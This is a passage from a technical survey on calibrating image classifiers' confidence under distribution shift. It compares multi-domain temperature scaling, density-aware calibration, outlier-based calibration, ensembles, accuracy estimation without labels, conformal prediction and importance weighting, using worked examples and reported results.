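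The last step doesn't require knowing which domain the input comes from. The table shows the average ECE for a 50-layer network on domains that the researchers didn't use for calibration. The cell images come from different runs of a microscopy experiment, and the landmark photographs come from different clients (separate holders of data).

| Data | Domains for calibration | Uncalibrated | One pooled temperature | Predicted temperatures |
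|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet images | Clean images, and corruptions at strengths 1 and 5 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Microscope images of cells | 4 experiments | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Photographs of landmarks | 30 clients | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The ImageNet result tests interpolation, since the unseen corruptions had strengths 2 to 4, between the strengths used for calibration. Yu and colleagues also ran a harder test, calibrating on strengths up to 4 and testing on strength 5. The predicted temperatures still beat the pooled one for all four networks, and the 50-layer network's ECE fell from 8.0% to 5.9%. But both methods raised EfficientNet-b1's ECE, from 6.4% without calibration to 10.5% with the pooled temperature and 8.3% with predicted temperatures. This network's training had included altered images, which may be why it handled severe corruption unusually well. The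 calibrator then made the wrong correction because it followed the pattern in the milder domains.

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a new domain. With high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\hat{\varepsilon}_k(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(P_w, P_{\text{new}}) + \lambda + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{p}{\sqrt{nK}}\right).$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is the average gap between the confidence from calibrator $h$ and that from the best calibrator of the same type for that domain. The first term on the right averages this error over the $K$ calibration domains, using the mixing weights $w_k$. The second term measures how far the new domain's inputs are from $P_w$, the closest mixture of the calibration domains. The third term, $\lambda$, is small only if a single calibrator can suit both that mixture and the new domain. The last term shrinks as $K$ and the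 number of examples per domain, $n$, grow. The symbol $p$ measures how flexible the calibrator is.

The bound gives no minimum number of domains. Adding ten hospitals with the same scanner would shrink the last term but not the distance to a hospital with a different scanner. A developer can estimate that distance from unlabelled inputs, but measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain, so the developer can't use the bound to certify a calibrator without them. In the experiments, four domains produced a large gain on cells, while 30 produced only a small one on landmarks.

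### Training a classifier to be calibrated in every domain

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use several domains to change the classifier itself. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill at one hospital but 95% at another. The classifier may be relying on a spurious feature, meaning one whose link to illness varies between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. A classifier is less likely to depend on such features if 90% of the patients it scores at 0.9 are ill at every hospital.

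A classifier that is calibrated in each domain is also calibrated on any mixture of those domains. If its predictions at 0.9 are right 90% of the time at each of two hospitals, they are right 90% of the time in any mix of the two groups of patients. Calibration on pooled data doesn't guarantee this. If predictions at 0.9 are right 85% of the time at the first hospital and 95% at the second, they are right 90% of the time when the hospitals contribute equally, but only 85% when every patient comes from the first.

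Wald and colleagues also prove a result for domains outside any such mixture. They consider a linear classifier for two classes, with features that are normally distributed within each class. If $d$ features are spurious and the classifier is perfectly calibrated in more than $2d$ sufficiently different domains, it must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then calibrated in every other domain that fits these assumptions, however much the spurious features change.

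With ten spurious features, that means at least 21 domains. The domains also have to vary in enough independent ways, a condition called "general position" in the proof. For example, 21 hospitals that all mark their X-rays in the same way are no more informative than one.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data in each domain and that illness is equally common in all of them, so it doesn't cover label shift. It is also hard to turn $2d$ into a number of hospitals for a deep network, because nobody can count the spurious features in a photograph. Wald and colleagues consider the theory more a motivation than a full justification for using their method in practice.

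In practice, they fine-tune the top layers of a network with an added penalty for calibration error in each training domain. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, this raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, compared with 71.2% for ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled domains. In satellite images from unseen regions, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. These results are good evidence that calibration across domains can improve accuracy in unseen domains, but they don't measure whether confidence matched accuracy there.

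### Using distance to set the temperature

Density-aware calibration, proposed by Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, needs no shifted data at all. It gives an input a higher temperature if the input lies further from the training data:

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x).$$

For each chosen layer $l$ of the network, $s_l(x)$ is the distance from the input's features to those of its $k$-th nearest training example. The researchers used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. They fitted the weights $w_l$ on labelled in-distribution examples by minimising the squared error of the probabilities, and didn't allow any weight to be negative, so greater distance cannot raise confidence. The rescaled logits then go to an ordinary calibrator.

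Suppose the method uses one layer, with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$. A familiar photograph at distance 0.2 gets a temperature of 1.4, and an unfamiliar one at distance 0.8 gets a temperature of 2.6. If both have the logits 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.58 for the familiar photograph and 0.47 for the unfamiliar one.

OOD detection researchers had already used this distance as a score. By itself, it would rank the second photograph as less familiar than the first but wouldn't give either one a confidence. The labelled ID examples show how errors increase with distance, and the calibrator extends that relation to greater distances, where it has no labels to check whether the relation holds.

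This extrapolation worked fairly well for artificial corruptions. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues averaged ECE over clean images and 18 types of corruption at five strengths. Adding the distances to temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 11.5% to 6.5% for a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 4.5% to 3.5% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. For Xception, another ImageNet network, the ECE stayed at about 8.8%. On clean images, the change in ECE across six networks ranged from a decrease of 0.4 points to an increase of 0.5.

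Detection also improved slightly. With ImageNet classes as ID data and photographs of other objects as semantic outliers, one network's AUROC rose from 84.9% to 85.5%.

The method can't respond to a shift that leaves inputs close to the training data. Su and colleagues' unseen subtypes may be such a case, since the Mahalanobis distance didn't separate them from seen ones. Nearest-neighbour distances from several layers might do better.

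Later work has replaced nearest neighbours with other measures of how familiar an input is. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates networks that locate objects in three dimensions. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common an input's features are in the training data. These estimates changed steadily as inputs moved away from the training distribution.

### The methods compared

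| Method | Labels needed | Shifted data needed | Effect on ID calibration | Assumption about the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy calibration set | ID calibration set | None | Often worse, though not with isotonic regression in the original tests | The target is about as difficult as the noisy images |
| ACE | ID calibration set | Unlabelled target inputs, ideally 64 or more | Almost none | Confidence falls when accuracy does |
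| Multi-domain temperature scaling | Calibration examples from every domain | Several labelled domains | Better in the calibration domains | The new domain resembles a mixture of the old ones |
| Training for calibration in every domain | Training examples from every domain | Several labelled domains | Training penalises calibration error in each domain directly | Spurious features vary enough between the training domains |
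| Density-aware calibration | ID calibration set, plus features of the training data | None | Small changes either way | Errors keep increasing with distance |

Roschewitz and colleagues call it "highly impractical" to assume that a developer has data from several domains at calibration time and that these domains reliably capture later shifts. Whether a developer has such data depends on the application. A company that supplies software to 20 hospitals may already have labelled data from each of them, while a developer with data from one hospital would have to collect more. In either case, a new hospital may differ from all those in the calibration data.

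Noise is easier to obtain, but a calibrator tuned on it can handle only shifts that the noise imitates well enough, as Roschewitz and colleagues also note. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues did, however, find lower calibration error on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds. The mixed results on ImageNet-V2 and sketches suggest that the benefit depends on the size of the natural shift.

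The original evidence for density-aware calibration came only from artificial corruptions. In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners and new locations, and found mixed effects. They concluded more generally that recent methods designed for shifts don't necessarily improve much on simpler calibrators.

A developer should also compare any of these methods with no calibration. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues measured the same average ECE, 3.8%, without calibration and with temperature scaling plus distances. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested ordinary calibrators on newer networks and found that the benefit shrank quickly as corruption grew more severe. Under severe shifts, calibration sometimes increased calibration error, most clearly for EVA. But it considerably reduced the error of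 ConvNeXt, another recent network, on the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2.

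## Can data unrelated to the task help calibration under shift?

Images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of bricks, fabrics or house numbers, can help calibrate a classifier's confidence, even under covariate shift. Detectors can also learn from these images as auxiliary outliers. Such images are much easier to obtain than labelled data from other hospitals or cameras.

Unrelated data helps because it makes a calibrator lower its confidences, and most classifiers are overconfident on shifted inputs. But pictures of bricks provide no evidence of how often a classifier is right about blurred pictures of dogs, so the reduction may be too small or too large.

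### Calibration on a mixture of ID inputs and outliers

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" introduced outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give near-uniform predictions on auxiliary outliers, and also tested its effect on calibration. The researchers trained classifiers on four datasets, then further trained a copy of each with outliers. They fitted a separate temperature for each original and each copy on 5,000 held-out ID images, or 10,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

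Each test set held equal numbers of ID images and semantic outliers, and every prediction on an outlier counted as wrong. The main measure was the root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\right)^2\right]}$$

The RMS calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. If confidence matches accuracy on half the inputs and is 0.90 too high on the other half, the ECE is 0.45 and the RMS error is 0.64. The researchers also reported the mean absolute error, which is the ECE with about 100 predictions in each bin.

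| Training data | RMS error, temperature scaling | RMS error, outlier exposure and temperature scaling | Mean absolute error, temperature scaling | Mean absolute error, outlier exposure and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 22.3% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

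Outlier exposure cut the RMS error by about half or more. Rescaling confidence so that its lowest possible value was zero cut the error further on CIFAR-10, to 6.7%, but made no difference on Tiny ImageNet, where having 200 classes already let confidence fall almost to zero.

These are good results for a classifier that receives many semantic outliers. They don't show whether confidence would match accuracy on blurred photos of dogs, because the test sets contained no covariate-shifted images of the classifier's own classes.

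Outlier exposure can also make a classifier badly underconfident on ID inputs. Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, measured ECE on ID test images for ensembles of five networks. Ordinary ensembles had an ECE of 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 3.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% and 8.4% for ensembles trained with outlier exposure. On 200 ImageNet classes, the ensemble trained with outlier exposure was right 83% of the time but had an ECE of 37%. If nearly all of that error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 47%.

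The figures for the ordinary ensembles were measured after temperature scaling. A fitted temperature would normally remove most of a 37-point gap, so Dereka and colleagues probably didn't scale the exposed ensembles. Anyone who trains with outliers should therefore fit a temperature on ID data afterwards, as the original researchers did.

### A temperature for each input, based on its energy

Kim and Kwon use outliers only to fit the calibrator, so the classifier and its predictions stay the same. Their method works as follows:

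1. Fit an ordinary temperature, $T_{\text{ts}}$, on labelled ID images.
2. Run the ID images and the outliers through the classifier, and compute the energy score of each, $F = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Large logits give a low energy.
3. Fit a normal distribution to the energies of the correct predictions, and another to the energies of the incorrect ones. Count every outlier as an incorrect prediction.
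4. Give each input $x$ the temperature

$$T(x) = T_{\text{ts}} - \theta_1 P_{\text{correct}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{incorrect}}(F(x)),$$

where $P_{\text{correct}}$ and $P_{\text{incorrect}}$ are the two fitted densities.

5. Choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise the squared error between the classifier's probabilities and the labels.

Outliers have no correct class, so Roschewitz and colleagues describe the method as giving each outlier a target of zero for every class. Probabilities that add up to one have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so this target favours near-uniform predictions.

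Suppose the ordinary temperature is 1.5, $\theta_1$ is 2 and $\theta_2$ is 5. The energies of correct predictions centre on −10 and those of incorrect ones on −6, both with a standard deviation of 2. An input with an energy of −10 then gets a temperature of 1.24, and one with an energy of −6 gets 2.44. The method raises confidence when an input's energy is typical of correct predictions and lowers it when the energy is typical of errors.

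In this example, an input with an energy of 0 gets a temperature of only 1.51, because normal densities fall towards zero on both sides. That is close to the temperature for an ordinary input, although the energy is even further from that of a typical correct prediction. Outliers with a wide range of energies would reduce this problem by widening the second distribution.

For CIFAR-10, Kim and Kwon used 5,000 ID images and 100 outliers. They used 400 outliers for CIFAR-100, and 12,500 ID images with 3,500 outliers for ImageNet. The outliers were images of house numbers for the CIFAR networks and images of textures for ImageNet. The table gives ECEs averaged over clean test images and five strengths of corruption.

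| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Energy method without outliers | Energy method with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet201 | 12.90% | 9.30% | 5.44% | 4.47% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 16.17% | 10.59% | 6.53% | 5.78% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet201 | 22.79% | 11.21% | 6.91% | 5.94% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 32.49% | 12.54% | 10.45% | 7.35% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet201 | 6.99% | 5.49% | 5.49% | 4.92% |
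| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 7.32% | 5.57% | 5.57% | 5.31% |

For DenseNet201 on CIFAR-10, about four fifths of the improvement over temperature scaling did not require outliers, but on ImageNet all of the improvement did.

The method also helped under larger covariate shifts, though the errors were still large. For DenseNet201, it lowered the ECE from 25.6% with temperature scaling to 17.1% on black-and-white sketches, and from 24.4% to 15.2% on artistic renditions.

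The kind of outlier hardly affected calibration. Replacing house numbers with textures changed the ECE from 4.47% to 4.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.94% to 5.88% on CIFAR-100.

The method improved detection only slightly. With textures as the test outliers, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 75.0%, compared with 74.8% for temperature scaling. On ImageNet it rose from 81.7% to 82.3%. The method uses outliers to fit only two parameters and a pair of distributions, while outlier exposure uses them to retrain the network's features.

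Kim and Kwon gave only their own calibrator access to outlier images, so their comparison doesn't show how much temperature scaling would have improved with the same images.

### Adding textures to ordinary temperature scaling

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this in 2025 with natural shifts instead of artificial corruptions. They used eight tasks:

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
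| Animal categories (Living17) | 17 | Subtypes within each category |
| Broader categories (Entity30) | 30 | Subtypes within each category |
| Wildlife photographs from camera traps | 182 | Location, frequency of species |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, frequency of disease |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Camera, patients, frequency of disease |
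| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining at different hospitals |
| Photographs of objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Image type, such as sketches or clip art; frequency of classes |

All eight tasks involve covariate shift, and four also involve label shift. For each task, the researchers trained six kinds of network from scratch and fine-tuned four or five already pre-trained on large general datasets. They did this with each of five training losses, producing 420 models.

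To add outliers to temperature scaling, they gave each texture photograph a uniform label, so for the chest X-ray classifier a picture of bricks counts as half "diseased" and half "no finding". They then added the textures to the ID calibration set and fitted one temperature in the usual way. They used about 10% as many textures as ID images, or roughly 2,300 textures for the 23,086 chest X-rays.

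Among single models trained from scratch, the calibrators that used outliers gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. Temperature scaling with outliers was the most consistent and did at least as well as Kim and Kwon's energy method. Differences between calibrators with and without outliers were statistically significant, but differences among those with outliers were not, so the outliers seem to matter more than the energy score.

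The same textures helped with both photographs and medical scans. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the networks' internal features and found that the textures were much closer to the ID images in some tasks than in others, but calibration improved either way. In detection, by contrast, outlier exposure tends to work better when the auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers.

The improvement often came with worse ID calibration. The researchers saw this trade-off on five tasks: both sets of categories, chest X-rays, eye disease and tissue slides. It was clearest for the calibrators with outliers, which sometimes had substantially higher ECEs on ordinary test images. For the fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with outliers still had the best average of ID and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

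The 10% share of outliers is less certain than the general benefit of including them. The researchers chose it after measuring how different shares affected ID and shifted calibration, and the best share varied between datasets. For most datasets and calibrators, changing the share from about 10% couldn't improve either ID or shifted calibration without worsening the other. A developer with no labelled shifted data can't repeat that test for a new task.

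Some training methods give similar results without any outliers. Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks with label smoothing, which spreads a little of the true class's weight across all classes, and a penalty on very concentrated predictions. Without a calibrator, these networks had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but they did not differ significantly from networks calibrated with outliers. This suggests that much of the benefit of textures comes simply from lowering confidence.

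### Why uniform labels can only lower confidence

The temperature-scaling loss explains this. Roschewitz and colleagues don't give the following derivation, but it follows directly from their procedure. With $\beta = 1/T$, an outlier with logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ and a uniform label adds the loss

$$-\beta \bar{z} + \log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_k},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the plain average of its logits. The slope of this loss with respect to $\beta$ is

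$$\sum_{k} q_k z_k - \bar{z}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ after rescaling. Larger logits get larger probabilities, so unless all the logits are equal, the weighted average is greater than the plain average and the slope is positive.

At the best temperature for the ID examples alone, the slope of their loss with respect to the inverse temperature $\beta$ is zero. Adding outliers with uniform labels makes the total slope positive, so the minimum moves to a smaller $\beta$, and thus a higher temperature. These outliers can't lower the temperature, whatever their content.

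The size of the change depends on the number of outliers and their logits. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's accuracy on shifted inputs.

### How much confidence falls in the two-class example

The two-class classifier from the section on held-out data makes the effect easy to calculate. Its logits differ by 4 on every input and it is right on 90% of ID inputs, so ordinary temperature scaling gives a confidence of 0.90. Now add $r$ outliers for each ID example, and assume that their logits also differ by 4. A uniform label counts as half right, so the condition for the best temperature gives a confidence of

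$$c = \frac{0.9 + 0.5r}{1+r}.$$

The last two columns show this confidence minus accuracy, first on ID inputs and then on shifted inputs where accuracy falls to 70% but the logits stay the same.

| Outliers per 100 ID examples | Temperature | Confidence | Gap on ID inputs | Gap on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0.900 | 0 points | +20 points |
| 10 | 2.17 | 0.864 | −3.6 points | +16.4 points |
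| 50 | 3.36 | 0.767 | −13.3 points | +6.7 points |
| 100 | 4.72 | 0.700 | −20 points | 0 points |

With 10 outliers per 100 ID examples, the calibrator removes less than a fifth of the overconfidence on the shifted inputs. For confidence to match accuracy on those inputs, the calibrator needs as many outliers as ID examples, which leaves the classifier 20 points underconfident on ID inputs. Nobody can find the right number from the outliers alone, because it depends on how far accuracy falls under the shift. If accuracy had fallen to 80%, 33 outliers per 100 ID examples would have been enough.

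Adding a small number of outliers can still be worthwhile. In this example, 10 per 100 bring confidence closer to accuracy on any shifted inputs with the same logits and an accuracy below about 88%. Many shifts lower accuracy further than that. On Su and colleagues' unseen subtypes, for instance, the best temperature was higher than on seen ones, so outliers would have moved the fitted temperature in the right direction.

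The effect also depends on the gap between the outliers' logits. If the gap is 2 instead of 4, 10 outliers per 100 ID examples lower the confidence only to 0.888. If the gap is 8, they lower it to 0.810. Outliers with a gap of 0, on which the classifier is already completely unsure, have no effect.

An image's appearance affects the temperature only through the logits. This may be why Kim and Kwon got nearly the same results with images of house numbers as with images of textures, and why the textures helped even with medical scans.

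In this example, a developer could get the same confidence of 0.864 without outliers by mixing each ID label with a uniform label that has a weight of 9.1%. With real classifiers the two methods would differ, because outliers have different logits from ID images. But any proposed benefit from a new outlier collection should be compared with this simpler way of raising the temperature.

### When lower confidence is the wrong correction

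Dong and colleagues show that confidence can stay calibrated when the inputs change, so some covariate shifts need no correction. In those cases, training on outliers harms calibration just as it does on ID inputs. Under label shift, the correct confidence may even rise, as it did for dogs at the kennel.

Newer networks aren't always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* compared three of them (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older designs, all trained on ImageNet. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary test images. On the newly collected photographs of ImageNet-V2, their uncalibrated ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points because the shift cancelled some of that underconfidence. The older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

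*Beyond Overconfidence* also found that uncalibrated ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. A calibrator for this network has to raise confidence, and outliers would weaken that correction. Outliers might help EVA. Ordinary temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest corruption strengths, so a smaller increase in confidence would probably have been better. The study didn't test calibrators fitted with outliers on either network.

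Roschewitz and colleagues found that outliers also improved calibration under shift for models they fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks. A developer can check for underconfidence by fitting an ordinary temperature on ID data. If the temperature is below 1, the network was underconfident on that data, and it may still be underconfident after a mild shift.

Kim and Kwon's method is more flexible because it sets a separate temperature for each input, but those temperatures depend only on the logits. In the two-class example, every input has the same energy before and after the shift, so the method gives every input the same temperature whether accuracy is 90% or 70%.

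Lehmann and colleagues are more pessimistic about calibrators in general, and concluded that the post-training methods they tried could not really fix calibration under shift. But they fitted their temperatures only on clean images, so their result isn't evidence against adding outliers to the fitting data. Their point that developers must measure calibration under shift still applies, because fitting a calibrator with outliers doesn't establish whether it lowers confidence by the right amount.

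A poorly chosen temperature harms only the confidences, whereas training with outlier exposure can also lower accuracy under covariate shift, as Li and colleagues found. Developers can keep the original temperature and return to it if the new one makes confidence too low.

### Why outliers hurt ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues found the opposite for ensembles, which they built by averaging the probabilities of three randomly chosen trained models. Adding outliers to the calibration set often worsened the ensembles' calibration under shift, notably for eye disease, mammograms and tissue slides. In-distribution calibration worsened even more. This happened whether they calibrated the models before or after averaging.

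A likely explanation is that averaging the networks' predictions already lowers confidence. Suppose three two-class networks make errors independently, and each is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated. When all three agree, the ensemble's confidence is 80%, and when one disagrees it is 60%. Its average confidence is 70.4%, but the majority is right 89.6% of the time, so the ensemble is underconfident by about 19 points.

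Real networks make many of the same errors, so the ensemble's underconfidence is smaller in practice. Under covariate shift, the underconfidence from averaging can offset the overconfidence that the shift causes. Training on outliers lowers confidence further. In the example, adding 10 outliers per 100 ID examples, with the same logit gap, would lower each network's confidence to 0.77 and increase the ensemble's underconfidence to 21 points.

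The order of calibration and averaging had a similar effect. Fitting a temperature for each model before averaging gave lower ECEs under shift than fitting a single temperature to the ensemble. On five tasks, fitting the temperature after averaging was better for ID inputs, probably because it then corrects the underconfidence that averaging causes.

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend using outliers only for single models. For ensembles, they recommend fitting an ordinary temperature to each model on ID data and then averaging the models' probabilities. This method, combined with fine-tuning large pre-trained networks, gave the best calibration in their study on ID inputs and under shift.

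## Can unlabelled data from the target replace labels?

A deployed classifier continually receives unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, so they are easy to collect. ACE already uses the average confidence on these inputs to set its mixture of calibrators. But unlabelled inputs can't replace labels on their own, because the same inputs are compatible with very different accuracies. They are enough only with an assumption about the shift, which can't be confirmed from the inputs.

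### Two worlds with the same scans

Suppose a classifier labels chest X-rays "diseased" or "no finding", and a hospital starts using it with a new scanner. Of the first 1,000 scans, 400 show a faint shadow that was not in any of the training images. The classifier labels all 400 "no finding". It is right on 500 of the other 600 scans.

If the shadow is a scanner artefact and those 400 patients are healthy, the classifier is right on 900 of the 1,000 scans. If the shadow is an early sign of disease in all 400, the classifier is right on only 500. The pixels are identical in both cases, and so are the features, logits and confidences.

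A calibrator that has only the scans must give the same confidences in both worlds. If it gives every scan 0.70, confidence is 20 points too low in the artefact world and 20 points too high in the disease world. Any other value would be off by more than 20 points in one of the two worlds.

Giving different scans different confidences doesn't avoid the problem. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, because putting all predictions into one bin can only let errors cancel. Average confidence is the same in both worlds while accuracy differs by 40 points, so ECE is at least 20% in one of them, however many unlabelled scans are available.

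### When can anyone estimate accuracy without labels?

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume that a developer knows the full distributions of ID inputs and labels, $p_s(x,y)$, and of target inputs, $p_t(x)$, which is more than any developer knows in practice. Even then, the developer can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if assumptions about the shift leave just one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels for each target input.

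If we know how likely each label is for each target input, we can calculate how often any classifier is wrong on those inputs.

For the "only if" part, suppose that two versions of $p_t(y \mid x)$ remain possible in a problem with classes 0 and 1. Let a classifier predict 0 wherever class 1 is more likely under the first version than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less likely. This classifier makes more errors under the first version, and the available information doesn't show which version is true.

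The theorem applies to methods that must work for every classifier. A particular classifier can have the same accuracy in both worlds by luck, for example if it had called 200 of the 400 shadowed scans "diseased". The theorem also rules out a method that calibrates every classifier without labels or assumptions, because calibrated confidences average out to the accuracy and would therefore reveal it.

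Garg and colleagues still propose a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out ID inputs below it equals the ID error rate. It then uses the share of target inputs below that threshold as its estimate of the target error rate. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of held-out ID inputs and its confidence is below 0.6 on 10% of them, the threshold is 0.6. If its confidence is below 0.6 on 25% of target inputs, ATC estimates an error rate of 25%, or an accuracy of 75%.

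The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. All the networks had temperatures fitted on ID data, and ATC used entropy instead of confidence as its score.

| Target inputs | Average confidence as the estimate | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Animal categories, seen subtypes under other shifts | 10.5 | 4.2 |
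| Animal categories, unseen subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Object categories, unseen subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC's estimates were accurate on many shifts but poor on unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues found that confidence falls much less than accuracy on this kind of shift. For the hospital's scans, ATC would give the same estimate in both worlds, so it would be wrong by at least 20 points in one of them.

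### Prediction sets without labels or assumptions

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by outputting a set of classes instead of one. Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration examples to choose these sets so that they contain the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for example 90%. Harder inputs get larger sets. The guarantee requires calibration and target inputs to come from the same distribution.

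Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proved what happens without that condition. Consider any procedure that has no target labels but guarantees $1-\alpha$ coverage for every possible relation between target inputs and labels. With $K$ classes, the average size of its sets in the worst case is at least

$$(1-\alpha)K.$$

To see why, suppose the true label is random, with each of the $K$ classes equally likely whatever the input. A set of $s$ classes then contains the true one with probability $s/K$, so 90% coverage requires sets that contain 90% of the classes on average. The procedure can't rule out this case using unlabelled inputs alone, so it has to allow for it.

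For a thousand classes, that means 900 classes per set. A procedure that ignored the image and included each class with probability 0.9 would do equally well. The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible relation between images and labels, so small sets can still contain the correct label most of the time on a particular target.

Doula's own method assumes the developer has unlabelled pairs of inputs, such as scans of the same patients from the old and new scanners. A network trained on these pairs learns to turn an old scan into an imitation of a new one. The developer converts the labelled old scans, keeps their labels and calibrates the classifier on them. For the shadowed scans, this would work only if the old scans contained some trace of whatever causes the shadow, because otherwise the network couldn't learn which converted scans should have a shadow.

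### Weighting ID examples under covariate shift

Covariate shift means that $p_t(y \mid x) = p_s(y \mid x)$. This is enough to satisfy Garg and colleagues' condition wherever the ID data include inputs like the target ones. Labelled ID examples then have the right labels but occur in the wrong proportions, which importance weighting corrects:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\ell(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

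The left side is the average loss on the target distribution, and the right side is a weighted average over ID examples. The density ratio $w(x)$ is how much more common an input is in the target than in the ID data. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, minimising the weighted average gives the temperature that labelled target data would give.

Suppose a calibration set has 800 photographs taken by day and 200 taken at night. A classifier is right on 760 of the day photographs and 120 of the night ones, so its accuracy is 88%. In use, 30% of the photographs are taken by day and 70% at night, and each kind looks the same as before. Each day photograph in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each night one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted number of right predictions is 760 × 0.375 + 120 × 3.5 = 705 out of 1,000, so the estimated accuracy in use is 70.5%. If the classifier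 has two classes and the same gap between its logits on every photograph, ordinary temperature scaling sets its confidence to 0.88, while weighted temperature scaling sets it to 0.705.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 1,000 photographs give an estimate about as precise as 390 equally weighted ones would. If the calibration set had only ten night photographs, each would need a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would be about 20.

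The method fails if the labelled data contain no night photographs, because the density ratio for night photographs would be infinite and there would be no labelled example to weight. It fails for the shadowed scans for the same reason. The ID data contain no shadows, so assuming covariate shift does not restrict the labels of the shadowed scans, and both worlds are compatible with that assumption.

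### Does weighting work when the weights are estimates?

Nobody knows the density ratio for real photographs, so developers have to estimate it. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) describes training a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell ID inputs from target inputs by their internal features. With equal numbers of both, if the discriminator gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the target, that input gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

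They tested this on handwritten digits from two collections, MNIST and USPS, and on photographs of office objects from Amazon's website and from a DSLR camera. The last column gives ECEs for calibrators fitted on labelled target data.

| Shift | Calibrator | Uncalibrated | ID data | Weighted ID data | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | Platt scaling | 20.6% | 25.8% | 7.7% | 2.3% |
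| MNIST to USPS | Temperature scaling | 20.6% | 19.6% | 13.0% | 4.2% |
| DSLR to Amazon | Platt scaling | 14.7% | 27.8% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| DSLR to Amazon | Temperature scaling | 14.7% | 14.5% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| Amazon to DSLR | Platt scaling | 3.8% | 8.2% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Amazon to DSLR | Temperature scaling | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Weighting helped a great deal in some rows and hurt in others. Pampari and Ermon suggest that the Amazon to DSLR failures came from having far more Amazon photographs than DSLR photographs, which may have led the discriminator to overfit. Small samples could also explain some of these failures, since even calibrators with target labels did worse there than no calibration.

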